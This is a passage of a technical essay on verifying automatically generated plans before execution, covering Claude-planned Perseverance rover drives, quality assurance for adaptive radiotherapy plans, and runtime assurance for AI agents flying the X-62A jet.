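The team then sent the plans through NASA's Deep Space Network. Perseverance drove 210 metres on 8 December and 246 metres on 10 December, choosing its exact path as it went.

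### Half a million variables and one patch of sand

JPL and Anthropic describe the purpose of the simulation differently. JPL says engineers used a "digital twin", a virtual replica of the rover, to verify over 500,000 telemetry variables and ensure the commands were fully compatible with the flight software. Anthropic says the simulation modelled over 500,000 variables to check the rover's projected positions and predict hazards along the route. Anthropic also says the mission uses this simulation every day, so it was probably SSim or something built around SSim.

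A simulator of this kind can partly do both jobs. It can reveal a command that the flight software would reject, or a sequence that would leave the software in the wrong state. With a good elevation map, it can also show that the rover would tilt too far on a slope. Drivers use such results to set the limits for each drive.

The figure of 500,000 counts quantities within a simulated drive, not drives or the different conditions a drive might face, so it can't serve as n in the 3/n bound. Repeating the run wouldn't help either, because SSim is deterministic.

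The simulator is also limited to what its maps contain. An elevation map records the shape of the ground but not how well it will support a wheel. *Learning to Drive on Mars* (Chiu, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) describes the same problem with the rover's onboard navigation, which also judges terrain by shape. Ground that looks passable can still make the wheels slip badly. If the planner and the simulator share an orbital map, both will miss any rock that is missing from it.

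The Spirit rover became embedded in soft soil in 2009, and Buntz notes that NASA eventually gave up trying to free it. Spirit's drivers also had software that checked command sequences for possible violations of flight and safety rules, according to Tech Briefs, an engineering magazine. But a sequence can pass even a perfect check against those rules and still send a rover into soft soil if nobody knows the soil is soft.

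Even the most realistic test possible, driving the same rover over the same ground, can wrongly predict how a later drive will go. In 2022 Perseverance tried to cross a sand ripple that it had crossed without trouble four months earlier. Verma and colleagues report that this time it slipped by 65.5%, advancing only about 35 centimetres for every metre its wheels should have carried it. The drivers had set a limit of 60%, so the rover stopped after 20 metres of a planned 200. They raised the limit and tried again three Martian days later, but the rover stopped on a second limit, which applies to average slip over a distance. It got across on the third attempt, a week after the first.

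Of the 163 drives attempted by October 2022, 15 (about 9%) stopped for unexpected reasons. One known software bug caused four of these stops, and a software crash caused a fifth. The other ten involved the ground or the rover's movement over it, such as excessive slip, too much tilt, or sand so featureless that the cameras could not track the rover's position. Presumably all these routes had passed simulation. If so, about 6% of drives were false acceptances due to the ground, though this counts a plan as bad if the drive ended early, and no stop had disabled the rover.

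The crash, like the deadlock on Deep Space 1, came from unlucky timing. A message reached one part of the flight software when the programmers hadn't expected it, and the rover shut down its software and rebooted. The team lost four days of driving and dealt with the fault by turning off the unneeded data file that had triggered the message.

### The planned path and the path driven

NASA's *Mapping Perseverance’s Route With AI* overlays two lines on an orbital image of the 10 December drive. One shows the path the wheels would have taken if the rover had followed Claude's waypoints, and the other shows the actual path, drawn from data the rover sent back afterwards.

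Human drivers set the opening stretch using the rover's photographs of the ground ahead, so any difference there did not come from the onboard navigation. JPL's announcement therefore exaggerates slightly when it describes the route as created "without the input of human route planners".

Beyond that stretch the rover steered itself with AutoNav, its self-driving software. JPL's *Visualizing Perseverance’s AI-Planned Drive on Mars* shows the rover building a height map of the ground as it drove, comparing several possible paths from moment to moment and choosing one. It could choose only paths inside the "keep-in zones" marked out in the plan. Departures from Claude's line in this part of the drive therefore came mainly from AutoNav, except where the drivers had edited the waypoints. NASA doesn't give the size of the departures or mark the edits, so the effects of AutoNav and the edits can't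 be separated further.

AutoNav also plans, but only a short way ahead, and nobody on Earth approves its individual choices. When the team checked Claude's plan, they were checking a set of waypoints and boundaries within which AutoNav would do its own planning. A completed drive is therefore weaker evidence that the waypoints were sound, because AutoNav may have steered around their faults.

The second drive took two and a half hours, averaging about 98 metres an hour. That matches AutoNav's average over the first 562 Martian days, which is a small sign that the drive wasn't unusually demanding for AutoNav.

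Two successful drives prove little, because even if they count as independent trials, they rule out only failure rates above about 78%. The earlier drives, planned by people, finished as intended 91% of the time, so two of those would both have succeeded about 82% of the time. Claude's second route could be trusted because people had examined it, and Claude's successful drive two days earlier added almost nothing to that trust.

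### What made a test of every plan affordable

The rover stands still while its drivers work, so a delay of a few hours reduces driving time but doesn't endanger it. Hazelrig and colleagues write that the mission needed a five-hour planning cycle from the day of landing, whereas the teams for Spirit, Opportunity and Curiosity had begun with 16 hours, split between two shifts. Twenty minutes of simulation fits into a five-hour cycle, but a full series of staged tests could not.

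The team also didn't have to build a simulator for these two drives. Its simulation tools descend from those of earlier rovers, and Tech Briefs describes how the Spirit and Opportunity version stored its predictions so that engineers could compare them with what the rover reported. A driver interviewed for Astronomy's *How Mars rover drivers navigate the Red Planet* remembers typing out individual drive commands for those missions and considers today's simulations much closer to reality. Claude could benefit from these existing tools because it wrote its commands in the language the drivers use. A new format would have needed at least a new translator, which would have had its own faults.

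The team reuses old plans to test the simulator and the flight software, so a route that will never be driven again can still serve as a test case. When a new version of the flight software arrives, the team converts hundreds of past plans to the new format and reruns them in simulation. Verma and colleagues also feed random command sequences through SSim, a method called fuzzing, which has exposed tens of fatal bugs in the flight software before they could occur on Mars.

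The last condition is that the executor can stop. While the rover moves, its software checks for dozens of faults eight times a second and for several others about once per metre. This is a simple form of runtime assurance, because standing still is the safe response to nearly everything. If AutoNav can't find a safe path, it ends the drive, which Verma and colleagues call a common, normal and helpful outcome. A merely poor route will usually delay the mission by a day or two.

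But stopping is safe only if the rover can start moving again, which Spirit could not do. A slip limit stops the rover only after its wheels have begun to slip, when it is already on the bad ground. The drivers' reading of the photographs therefore matters more for soft soil than for rocks, which AutoNav can detect and avoid.

Giving the rover more freedom also means that each plan needs more testing. Since October 2023, an onboard scheduler has been able to move activities around when conditions such as battery charge or temperature differ from the forecast, so one simulated timeline no longer covers everything the rover might do that day. Hazelrig and colleagues' slides on validating this system include a step labelled "Simulate the Multiverse", which presumably means simulating one plan many times under different conditions. At 20 seconds a run, this is still practical, provided that somebody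 chooses the right conditions.

### Since December 2025

NASA does not appear to have announced a third AI-planned drive. In August 2026, Loupia's *Le rover Perseverance roule désormais presque seul sur Mars* still described AI route preparation as a tool the agency was testing. That October, Perseverance broke the record for distance driven on another world, at just over 45 kilometres. JPL's *NASA’s Perseverance Sets Off-World Record for Total Distance Driven* (2026) credits AutoNav, which has assessed the terrain for more than 90% of that distance, working between waypoints "selected by rover planners on Earth".

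After the two drives, the engineers estimated that using Claude would halve the time needed to plan a route. This forecast concerns writing routes more than checking them. If the team uses the time saved for more drives, reviewing photographs and flight rules will take up a larger share of the work.

The newest driving software lets the rover check its position against orbital maps in the middle of a drive, but it doesn't address soft ground. To predict slip from the rover's photographs, Chiu and colleagues, several of them at JPL, trained a model on 45 kilometres of Perseverance's driving. On days held back from training, it flagged about 70% of the image points that counted as hazardous, which included protruding rocks as well as high-slip ground. Severe slip is the most important hazard for the model to recognise, but the data contain few examples of it, partly because the drivers are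 good at avoiding places where it might happen. The team also tried the system on a rover on Earth, where it steered around boulders. That trial took place mainly on flat ground with large rocks as the obstacles, which AutoNav can already detect, so it revealed little about how the system handles sand.

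## Radiotherapy: plans made while the patient waits

Perseverance can stand still for hours while its drivers check a route, but hospital staff can't take that long to check a radiation plan for a patient on the treatment table, because the patient's organs keep moving and the plan soon stops fitting them. Some hospitals now make a new plan at each visit while the patient lies in position. To do so, they have had to give up a test they used to run on every plan before treatment.

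Most external radiotherapy uses a linear accelerator, a machine that aims X-rays at the tumour from several directions. In intensity-modulated radiotherapy (IMRT), thin metal leaves slide in and out of the beam so that the tumour receives a high dose and surrounding organs receive less. Planning software chooses the leaf positions and the amount of radiation, and calculates the dose that should result. Here the software is the planner and the accelerator is the executor.

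### Measuring each plan in a phantom

The planning software may calculate the dose wrongly, or the accelerator may not deliver what the plan specifies. *Tolerance limits and methodologies for IMRT measurement-based verification QA* (Miften, Olch and colleagues, 2018) describes the usual safeguard, patient-specific quality assurance. Before the first treatment, a physicist delivers the patient's plan to a phantom, a dummy made of uniform material with radiation detectors inside, and compares the measured dose with the dose the software calculates for the phantom. If they agree, the physicist infers that the dose in the patient will also be accurate enough.

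This is a plan-level test on the real machine, and it used to be practical because each plan ran many times. *Validation of a patient-specific quality assurance tool for offline analysis* (Nasrallah, Zeverino and colleagues, 2025) used the plans of four prostate patients, each prescribed 39 treatments, or fractions. One measurement could cover all 39 fractions, but if every fraction had a new plan, the hospital would need 39 measurements.

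Physicists use two main kinds of detector. An ion chamber measures the dose at a single point, and Miften and colleagues advise against using a plan if that measurement differs from the planned dose by more than 3%. A detector array measures many points at once, which makes the comparison harder. Where the dose falls steeply, a shift of one millimetre can cause a large difference in dose that has no medical importance. The gamma index therefore allows for a small error in dose, position, or both.

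With limits of 3% and 2 mm, the software takes a measured point and works out the following for each nearby point in the calculated dose:

√[(distance ÷ 2 mm)² + (dose difference ÷ 3%)²]

Gamma is the smallest of these values, and the measured point passes if gamma is no more than 1. If a detector reads 4% more than the calculated dose at the same spot, that spot alone gives 4 ÷ 3 = 1.33, which would fail. But if the calculated dose one millimetre away differs from the reading by only 1.5%, the value there is √(0.5² + 0.5²) = 0.71, and the point passes. In a region where the dose hardly changes from place to place, no nearby spot would match better, and the measured point would fail.

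The gamma pass rate is the percentage of points that pass, usually excluding those with very low doses. Miften and colleagues treat 95% or more as normal, and below 90% they would use the plan only if the failed points have no clinical importance. The pass rate is a crude summary. At 95%, 50 of 1,000 points fail, and they might be scattered harmlessly or clustered at the edge of the spinal cord. The 3% dose tolerance is also normally a share of the maximum dose, so at a point that should receive a fifth of the maximum, an error of 15% of the local dose still passes.

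### One session on the treatment table

The bladder and rectum fill and empty between visits, and the prostate shifts with them. A plan based on one earlier scan can therefore miss part of the target or give a healthy organ too much radiation, as *Dosimetric Validation of Ethos Online Adaptive Radiotherapy for Prostate Cancer* explains. Online adaptive radiotherapy deals with this by replanning during the visit. Varian's Ethos system replans using a cone-beam CT (CBCT) scanner built into the treatment machine.

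Before the course begins, staff set the goals for the patient's treatment and make a reference plan, which physicists measure in a phantom in the usual way. *CBCT-Based Online Adaptive, Ultra-Hypofractionated Radiotherapy for Prostate Cancer* describes each visit after that. The machine scans the patient, and AI software outlines the organs that matter most to the plan. An oncologist reviews the outlines and corrects them if necessary. The software then adds a safety margin around the region to be treated, in this case 3 mm towards the back and 5 mm in other directions.

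Ethos now produces two plans. The scheduled plan applies the original plan to that day's anatomy, and the adapted plan is a new plan made for the same anatomy. Staff can't adjust details of the adapted plan because the optimisation is fully automatic, as Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023) point out in *Clinical experience on patient-specific quality assurance for CBCT-based online adaptive treatment plan*. A second program, Mobius3D, recalculates the dose as a check. Staff compare the two plans and approve one, which the accelerator then delivers. The patient stays on the table throughout.

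To measure the adapted plan before treatment, staff would have to take the patient off the table and put a phantom in their place. By the time the patient was back in position, the organs would probably have moved and the plan would be out of date. A quicker measurement would not solve this. Testing on Deep Space 1, by contrast, was limited by a shortage of time and equipment.

Staff can fall back on the scheduled plan, whose beams physicists have already measured, but it may no longer fit the patient. The new plan should fit better but hasn't been measured. *Quality assurance for on-table adaptive magnetic resonance guided radiation therapy* (Rippke, Schrenk and colleagues, 2022) reports that doctors in Heidelberg, using a different system called the MRIdian, which uses MRI scans, chose a newly adapted plan for 362 of 466 fractions and the original for the other 104.

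Measuring the reference plan gives only limited information about the adapted plans. Shen and colleagues compared the reference and adapted plans of 98 patients using the modulation factor, which reflects how heavily a plan shapes its beams. The factor differed by at least 10% in 45 patients.

### What measurements after treatment found

Zhao, Stanley and colleagues (2022), in *Do we need patient-specific QA for adaptively generated plans?*, took plans that Ethos had already delivered and measured them in phantoms. The 16 patients had a range of cancers, including six of the prostate and two each of the cervix, breast and central chest. For each patient, they measured the scheduled plan and five randomly chosen adapted plans with an ion chamber. They also measured the scheduled plan and two of those adapted plans with a detector array, and ran these through Mobius3D.

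| Test | Plans | Mean, scheduled | Mean, adapted | Worst result | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ion chamber, difference from expected dose | 16 scheduled, 80 adapted | 1.7% | 1.3% | 2.9% | At most 3% |
| Detector array, gamma pass rate at 3%/2 mm | 16 scheduled, 32 adapted | 99.2% | 99.0% | 97.5% | At least 95% |
| Mobius3D, gamma pass rate at 5%/3 mm | 16 scheduled, 32 adapted | 99.1% | 99.0% | 98.6% | At least 95% |

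All 96 chamber measurements and all 48 array measurements passed, and the adapted plans did about as well as the scheduled ones. Zhao and colleagues conclude that clinics may not need to measure every adapted plan. But the worst plan passed the chamber test only narrowly, at 2.9% off against a limit of 3%. The researchers also placed the chamber where the dose was high and fairly even, which is where agreement is easiest to get.

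Only the adapted plans help show whether an unmeasured plan is safe. With 95% confidence, the 3/n bound puts the failure rate below about 4% for the 80 chamber measurements and below about 9% for the 32 array measurements. These rates cover only failures to deliver the expected dose in a phantom, so they don't include plans that target the wrong place.

Even those limits assume 80 independent trials, but the 80 plans came from only 16 patients. A patient's five plans share the same treatment goals, tumour site and general anatomy, so if the software handles an awkward shape badly in one plan, it probably does in the others too. A standard correction divides 80 by 1 + 4ρ, where ρ is the correlation between results for the same patient. With ρ at 0.5, the 80 plans count as about 27 independent ones and the limit rises to around 11%. If a patient's plans always pass or fail together, they count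 as 16 and the limit is 17%.

Shen and colleagues avoided this by measuring one adapted plan from each of their 98 patients later on the day of treatment. All 98 plans passed, at tolerances of 2% and 2 mm and a required pass rate of about 90%, which gives an upper limit of about 3% on the failure rate. Measuring new patients therefore taught them more than measuring more plans from the same patients would have. But all the plans came from one hospital, and an error in its system setup could affect every patient.

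Shen and colleagues also call Mobius3D a reliable indicator of failure, but their data can't show that. No plan failed the measurement, including the few that Mobius3D flagged, so the study couldn't test whether Mobius3D would catch a failing plan. The Zhao study has the same gap. Both studies are evidence that the planner rarely produces an undeliverable plan, but they don't measure how often the checker accepts one.

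### Whether the old test caught bad plans

Physicists were arguing about the phantom measurement before online adaptation became common. In 2012, *Evaluation of the efficiency and effectiveness of independent dose calculation* compared phantom measurement with an independent calculation followed by analysis of the machine's log files, and warned that measurements might not be sensitive enough to catch many kinds of failure.

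The strongest evidence for this comes from outside audits. An American body, the Imaging and Radiation Oncology Core, asks clinics that want to take part in clinical trials to treat a standard phantom of the head and neck. *Institutional patient specific IMRT QA does not predict* (2014) compared 855 of these audit results with the clinics' own measurements of the same plans. The clinics' tests had flagged only 2% to 18% of the plans that failed the audit, depending on how the researchers interpreted the results. No pass mark separated good plans from bad ones well.

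Some audit failures may have come from steps that a clinic's own measurement doesn't cover, such as positioning the phantom, but this can't explain all of them. *Survey results of 3D-CRT and IMRT quality assurance practice* cites work in which dose calculation errors affected 68% of failing audit phantoms and 17% of passing ones. Comparing the measured dose with the calculated one should reveal such errors.

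In *Independent recalculation outperforms traditional measurement* (2019), the auditors recalculated 339 plans with Mobius3D and found this method 12 times as sensitive to failing plans as the clinics' measurements. Neither method was good at finding modest errors.

The second argument for dropping the test is that clinics rarely change a plan that fails it. *A six-year review of more than 13,000 patient-specific IMRT QA results* (Pulliam, Followill and colleagues, 2014) covers 13,003 plans at a large cancer centre in Houston, of which 301 failed the ion chamber test. Physicists remeasured most of these at another point in the phantom, and 188 passed at the first new location. The clinic treated these patients with the plan unchanged. It made a new plan in only three cases and adjusted the amount of radiation in a few others. Ninety-five plans failed the gamma test, including five that had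 also failed the chamber test, and the clinic did not change any plan because of a gamma failure.

The records understate the number of failures because when a reading was just outside the limit, such as 3.1%, staff typically repeated it at the same spot and recorded only the second reading if it passed. A clinic that repeats a test until the plan passes isn't using the test to decide whether to treat.

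But the Houston measurements were more useful for showing where the planner was weak. The failure rate was 2.3% overall and varied widely by type of cancer. Only 11 of 1,831 genitourinary plans failed (0.6%), compared with 54 of 341 stereotactic spine plans (16%) and 11 of 52 for mesothelioma (21%), a cancer that often needs very large treatment fields. The spine and mesothelioma plans made up 3% of the total and more than a fifth of the failures. Pulliam and colleagues link many of the repeated failures to known limits in how the planning software modelled very small or very large fields. Physicists could find such weaknesses from a sample of plans if the sample included enough of the rare types.

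In *Treatment plan prescreening for patient-specific quality assurance measurements*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2022) tested whether an independent calculation could decide which plans to measure. Of 207 plans, 14 had failed when measured in a phantom. The researchers set the calculation's pass mark high enough to flag all 14, so its perfect score on them was guaranteed. That pass mark also flagged about 54 plans that had passed. On 110 new plans, it flagged 33, including the only one that failed measurement, a complex breast plan that staff fixed by slowing the leaves down. One failure is too few to establish how sensitive the method is. The 77 plans it didn't flag could have skipped the phantom, saving about five minutes each, not counting set-up.

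### A checker that can make the same mistake

The case for keeping some measurements depends on how independent the checker is from the planner. Suppose that a planner produces a bad plan once in 100 tasks and a checker overlooks one bad plan in ten. If the two go wrong for unrelated reasons, a bad plan gets through once in 1,000 tasks. Now suppose that half the bad plans come from faulty data about the machine that both programs use. The checker accepts all of those and overlooks a tenth of the others, so the rate becomes

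0.005 + 0.005 × 0.1 = 0.0055,

or about 1 in 180. Better code in the checker could never bring this below 1 in 200, because the remaining error is in the shared data.

A separate checking program can therefore still be wrong in the same way as the planner if the two share a method, data about the machine or a description of the task. When one AI model both writes and reviews a plan, the planner and checker share nearly everything. The Deep Space 1 team reduced the overlap by writing its list of requirements separately from the planner's domain model.

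On Ethos, Mobius3D calculates the dose by a different method, but Varian supplies both programs. Shen and colleagues warn that the shared supplier could bias the results, and they recommend a truly independent calculation before clinics stop measuring altogether. Zhao and colleagues give the example of planning software whose beam model suits large fields but may be inaccurate for small ones. A plan with many small openings could then pass the second calculation, and only a measurement would show the discrepancy.

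This also limits what we can conclude about Ethos from the 2019 audit study. The auditors ran Mobius3D with beam models they had built themselves, so its success shows the value of recalculating with independent data about the machine. A clinic that runs Mobius3D as supplied with Ethos may get less protection.

The supplied model probably contains an error. Wesołowska, Iwanowska-Hanke and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison of dosimetric verification results and plan complexity for treatment plans*, measured 24 Ethos plans in Warsaw and found that the calculated dose was on average about 1.6% lower than the measured one. Zhao and colleagues had found a similar offset and attributed it to a difference in settings between Ethos and Eclipse, the other Varian system, on which they had calculated the expected doses. But the Warsaw team calculated its doses in Ethos itself and still found the offset.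 It suspects that the software models the gaps between the metal leaves slightly wrongly, which hospitals can't correct because Varian supplies the model in a fixed form.

An offset of 1.6% is within the 3% limit but uses up about half of it. A second calculation with limits of 5% and 3 mm, as in the Zhao study, would probably miss the offset even if the calculation were perfect. A comparison with another company's software might reveal it. *Commissioning a standalone adaptive radiotherapy linac in a multi-vendor environment* reports that, at one hospital, Ethos gave doses about 2% lower than RayStation, another supplier's planning system, for the same plans.

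### Errors that came in with the outlines

Most of the failures Rippke and colleagues found in everyday treatment were of another kind. Their hospital had listed 84 ways adaptive treatment could go wrong and concluded that the manufacturer's second dose calculation didn't cover all of them. So the team wrote a program, APART, to compare each adapted plan with the original. It took less than a minute and ran at the same time as the second calculation, so it didn't keep the patient waiting.

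Between February and November 2020, the second calculation found nothing wrong with any of the 362 adapted plans. APART led staff to change nine of them, or 2.5%. In four, someone had accidentally deleted a slice from the outline of a tumour or organ. Another four had mistakes in the target or its safety margin. One of these had a margin of 3 mm instead of 5 mm, which APART caught because the total target volume had shrunk by 55% while the tumour outline inside it had grown. The ninth plan delivered a large amount of radiation through an opening of only 0.66 square centimetres, where small machine errors matter more.

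The second calculation missed the eight outline errors because it used the same outlines. It correctly calculated the dose for a plan that aimed at the wrong region. A phantom measurement would also have missed them, because the accelerator would have delivered that plan accurately. So the test that hospitals gave up could have caught at most one of the nine errors. The bounds from the Zhao and Shen studies therefore also leave out the most common type of error in Heidelberg.

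APART's sensitivity led to many false alarms. It reported large volume changes in 143 plans that turned out to be acceptable, and gaps in the outlines of 57 plans, of which only four were accidental. Someone has to judge each warning while the patient is on the table. *Safety and Efficiency Analysis of Operational Decision-Making* (2024) identified cognitive biases among staff who make such decisions during online adaptation, and recommended both training to counter them and changes to the technology. Because most warnings are false alarms, there is a clear risk that staff will start to dismiss them. Rippke and colleagues still preferred too many warnings to too few, and the nine plans changed in ten months are a fair argument for that.

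### What hospitals do instead

Hospitals have replaced the measurement before treatment with several checks, only some of which apply to the plan at hand. The one check every plan gets is an independent calculation. Xu and colleagues note that in 2021 the American Association of Physicists in Medicine recommended a second dose calculation, or a simpler check on the amount of radiation, for every intensity-modulated plan.

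Clinics continue to measure a sample of plans after treatment. Zhao and colleagues suggest doing this every couple of months and after any major software upgrade. These audits are more likely to detect a fault that affects many plans. If a fault affects every plan, one measurement may be enough. If it affects one plan in ten, 30 randomly chosen plans will include at least one affected plan 96% of the time. For a fault in one plan in 100, the figure is only 26%, and a clinic would have to measure about 300 plans to reach 95%. Audits are therefore good at finding faults in the planner or the machine but often miss isolated bad plans. The Houston records suggest that choosing more of the rare or complex cases would improve the odds.

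The measurements can remain useful long after the patient's treatment. In *Improvements in treatment planning calculations motivated by tightening IMRT QA tolerances*, physicists applied stricter limits to existing measurements of 180 plans, all of which had passed a loose test. As the title indicates, this led them to improve the planning calculations, which benefited later patients.

Upgrades need attention because they change the planner whose record the clinic relies on. Wesołowska and colleagues remade their 24 plans after moving from Ethos 1.0 to 2.0. The new version used 12% less radiation output and simpler beam shapes, and every plan still passed the chamber test. The offset hardly changed, although the upgrade included a new model of the leaves. But under strict gamma limits of 2% and 2 mm, the share of measurements with a pass rate of at least 95% fell from 73% to 54%. The team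 doesn't consider the new plans worse to deliver, but advises clinics to reset their local limits after the upgrade. These were ordinary plans made in advance, so the comparison tests the software's optimiser and dose model more than the adaptive session.

Testing the whole session requires a phantom that can stand in for the patient. The American Society for Radiation Oncology (ASTRO) published a white paper, *Quality and Safety Considerations for Adaptive Radiation Therapy*, in 2024. According to *Development of a phantom-based end-to-end QA workflow for online adaptive radiotherapy* (Niedling, Schindhelm and colleagues, 2026), the white paper acknowledges that clinics can't always measure each adapted plan and recommends tests that run from the scan to the delivered dose, ideally with independent measurements.

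Niedling and colleagues built such a test for Ethos. They put a 3D-printed section of a male pelvis into a phantom and altered its planning scan so that the prostate appeared 10 mm out of place. Ethos then scanned the phantom and made an adapted plan for its real anatomy. The team swapped the pelvis for a detector and delivered the plan. Six normal runs gave gamma pass rates of at least 99.8%, which became the limit for the test. The team then deliberately introduced errors. A selection of these errors shows how well the pass rate tracked the harm, measured by the change in the dose that at least 98% of the target receives.

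| Deliberate error | Gamma pass rate (3%/2 mm) | Change in target dose | Caught by the 99.8% limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beam direction off by 3° | 99.8% | 1.2% | No |
| Beam direction off by 5° | 97.6% | 3.3% | Yes |
| 1% too much radiation | 100.0% | 1.0% | No |
| 3% too much radiation | 93.2% | 3.1% | Yes |
| Scan taken with the head setting | 93.1% | 23.1% | Yes |
| Scan taken with a low-voltage setting | 96.4% | 12.7% | Yes |

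The errors the test missed were small. But the low-voltage scan changed the target dose by almost 13% and would have passed the general 95% limit. The test caught it only because it used a tighter limit, based on six earlier runs that showed how little the results vary when the system is working properly. A clinic can set a limit this tight for one standard case that it repeats, but a limit for all patients has to allow for the differences between them.

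The test also left out the part of the session where Heidelberg's staff had found most of their errors. The AI that outlines organs did not work on the phantom, apparently because the plastic around the pelvis looked nothing like a body. It mostly copied the old outlines across, so the team had to draw the new ones by hand. A phantom realistic enough for radiation measurements may not be realistic enough for an AI model trained on people.

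Data from the treatment machine can record every fraction, including those that no audit samples. Nasrallah and colleagues tested this on the Radixact, an accelerator whose leaves are either open or closed, with a detector that picks up the beam on the far side of the patient. They used its signal to work out how long each leaf had been open and compared that with the plan. They introduced timing errors into eight patients' plans and delivered the altered plans to a phantom. The leaf times predicted dose errors better than the gamma index did, although gamma was more sensitive to one category of error in head and neck plans. Some of the researchers work for the machine's manufacturer. As a simple form of runtime assurance, the machine also stops the beam if any leaf's timing is off by more than 70 milliseconds.

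A check after treatment comes too late to change the plan it examines, but doctors can often still correct for an error in the remaining fractions. If one of 39 equal fractions delivers 10% too much, the total dose rises by only about 0.3%, so hospitals can accept more uncertainty about a single plan. In a course of five fractions, the same error adds 2% to the total and leaves fewer chances to correct it. More than half of the 98 patients in the Shen study were having stereotactic body radiotherapy, which gives the dose in a few large fractions.

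## The X-62A: flying changed AI pilots within hours

Since December 2022, the US Air Force has let AI agents fly the X-62A fighter jet, sometimes only hours after engineers changed them. A jet can hit the ground within seconds of a bad command, whereas a course of radiotherapy spreads the effect of one bad plan over many treatments. The flights were possible largely because the jet has an older safety system, which the engineers left unchanged and which disengages the AI when the jet approaches a limit.

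The X-62A, also called VISTA, is a two-seat F-16 that the Air Force Test Pilot School flies from Edwards Air Force Base in California. Its computers can make it handle like other aircraft. According to the Air Force Research Laboratory, AI agents flew it on 12 flights between 1 and 16 December 2022. Some agents came from the laboratory's programme and practised long-range combat. Others practised dogfighting and came from Air Combat Evolution (ACE), a programme run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. Their opponents on those flights were simulated, and a safety pilot was on board to take over if necessary.

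Between flights, engineers changed a controller, not a written plan. Search (2025) explains in *Training Environment for High Performance Aircraft Reinforcement Learning* that the ACE agents worked the stick, rudder and throttle. They responded to the situation from moment to moment and produced no route or list of actions that anyone could read beforehand. But a version that flies once or twice before engineers replace it has almost no track record, much like a one-off plan. The case can therefore show how far a team can rely on limiting the harm an untested program can do, but not how to judge a plan before execution.

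### From simulation to flight and back

Developers trained the agents in simulation. Search, an Air Force test pilot, says the agents went through software-in-the-loop and then hardware-in-the-loop simulation before live flight. Each flight included many short tests with different starting conditions and simulated opponents. Engineers then used the recorded data to improve the agents and the computer models of the aircraft. They could swap agents in minutes, and the laboratory's team updated agents and flew them again within hours. The laboratory's announcement doesn't list the ground checks that an updated agent had to repeat, but there can't have been time for many.

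The turnaround of hours applied only to updating an agent that had already been through the longer preparation. Search describes months of detailed planning among dozens of organisations, and more months for each team to learn the project's software. One team from the Air Force and MIT took a new type of neural network from training to flight within six months, which was quick for the programme. Search was presenting a simpler training tool, so he had a reason to stress how slow the existing process was, but his description is consistent with the official accounts of rapid updates.

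The programme reached dogfights against crewed F-16s in less than a year. Kohler (2024) reports in *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* that the team changed over 100,000 lines of flight-critical software across 21 flights in that time. That is almost 4,800 lines per flight, but line counts are a poor measure of how much an AI agent has changed, because retraining can completely alter its behaviour without changing any code.

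The team also skipped a planned "subscale phase" and went straight to a full-size jet, saving a year or more, according to DARPA's *ACE Program’s AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023). The skipped phase would presumably have used smaller aircraft to expose dangerous faults without risking a pilot or an expensive jet. The X-62A's safety system already reduced that risk. Tests on smaller aircraft might also have revealed little about how the agents would fly an F-16. Search makes a similar point about drone simulations, whose results probably don't carry over because drones differ so much in speed and manoeuvrability.

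DARPA mentions "some differences compared to simulation-based results" in flight, but no major issues. It doesn't specify the differences, so it is impossible to tell how much they mattered or whether better simulation would have found them. The comparison also left out a large source of error, because the agents didn't have to work out the opponent's position and movements from sensors. Search notes that they received these as data from the opponent.

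The team kept a form of limited live use. It began the dogfights with defensive manoeuvres and only later let the jets approach nose to nose, coming within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour. Kohler reports that the safety pilots never had to switch the AI off during the dogfights. The automatic safety system may still have stepped in, but neither Kohler nor DARPA says how often. The 21 flights also aren't a record for any one agent, because the software kept changing.

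The safety system, by contrast, could build up a record. The Air Current, an aviation news outlet, reports that it dates from the late 1990s and monitors over 200 limits. The 2022 upgrade gave the jet more computing power but left the system's core unchanged. When the jet approaches a limit, a "safety trip" disengages the experimental software, stabilises the aircraft and transfers control to the safety pilot. Bill Gray, the school's chief test pilot, told the outlet that every AI test had counted as "low risk", meaning no riskier than flying an F-16 normally. That rating rests mainly on the safety trips and the safety pilot, since Gray called the agents "completely unproven".

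### How runtime assurance works

The safety trips are a form of runtime assurance. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes the general design. Engineers set limits on quantities such as the aircraft's altitude, speed and the force on its wings. A monitor that doesn't rely on the AI compares measurements with these limits many times a second. Just before the aircraft would become unable to stay within a limit, a switch cuts off the AI's commands and a fallback controller takes over. The fallback performs a simple manoeuvre that engineers have already tested, such as levelling the wings and pulling up.

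The monitor has to switch to the fallback before the aircraft reaches the limit, while the fallback can still keep the aircraft from crossing it. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall and travelling at 100 miles per hour. It hasn't hit anything yet, but no controller can prevent the crash.

Suppose a jet must stay above 10,000 feet and is descending at 500 feet per second. The fallback needs one second to react and level the wings, during which the jet falls 500 feet. It then pulls up and reduces the descent rate steadily to zero over six seconds. The average rate during the pull-up is 250 feet per second, so the jet falls another 1,500 feet. The switch must happen at or above

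10,000 + 500 × 1 + (500 × 6) ÷ 2 = 12,000 feet.

If the jet descends twice as fast and the fallback pulls up equally hard, the jet takes twice as long to level off and loses four times as much height.

| Descent rate | Fall before pull-up | Fall during pull-up | Lowest safe switching altitude |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 ft/s | 250 ft | 375 ft | 10,625 ft |
| 500 ft/s | 500 ft | 1,500 ft | 12,000 ft |
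| 1,000 ft/s | 1,000 ft | 6,000 ft | 17,000 ft |

A monitor that always switched at 12,000 feet would switch too late in the fastest dive, which would bottom out at 5,000 feet. The monitor must therefore use descent rate as well as altitude. It doesn't need information about which agent is flying or why the agent dived, so engineers don't have to recalculate anything when they change the agent. This is the main argument for using runtime assurance with fast-changing software. Hobbs and colleagues point out that engineers don't need to verify the safety mechanism again after changing the main controller.

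Ordinary F-16s carry a similar system for human pilots, the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS). In May 2016 a student pilot over Arizona passed out in a hard turn, and his jet dropped from over 17,000 feet to less than 8,000 in under ten seconds. The system rolled the wings level, pulled up and recovered the jet less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

With a large safety margin, the system interrupts flying that would have been fine. The designers of Auto GCAS asked pilots to fly towards the ground and pull up when they felt they had to. They decided from the results that an automatic recovery should begin no more than 1.5 seconds before the last possible moment. One pilot thought a single false recovery would make pilots turn the system off.

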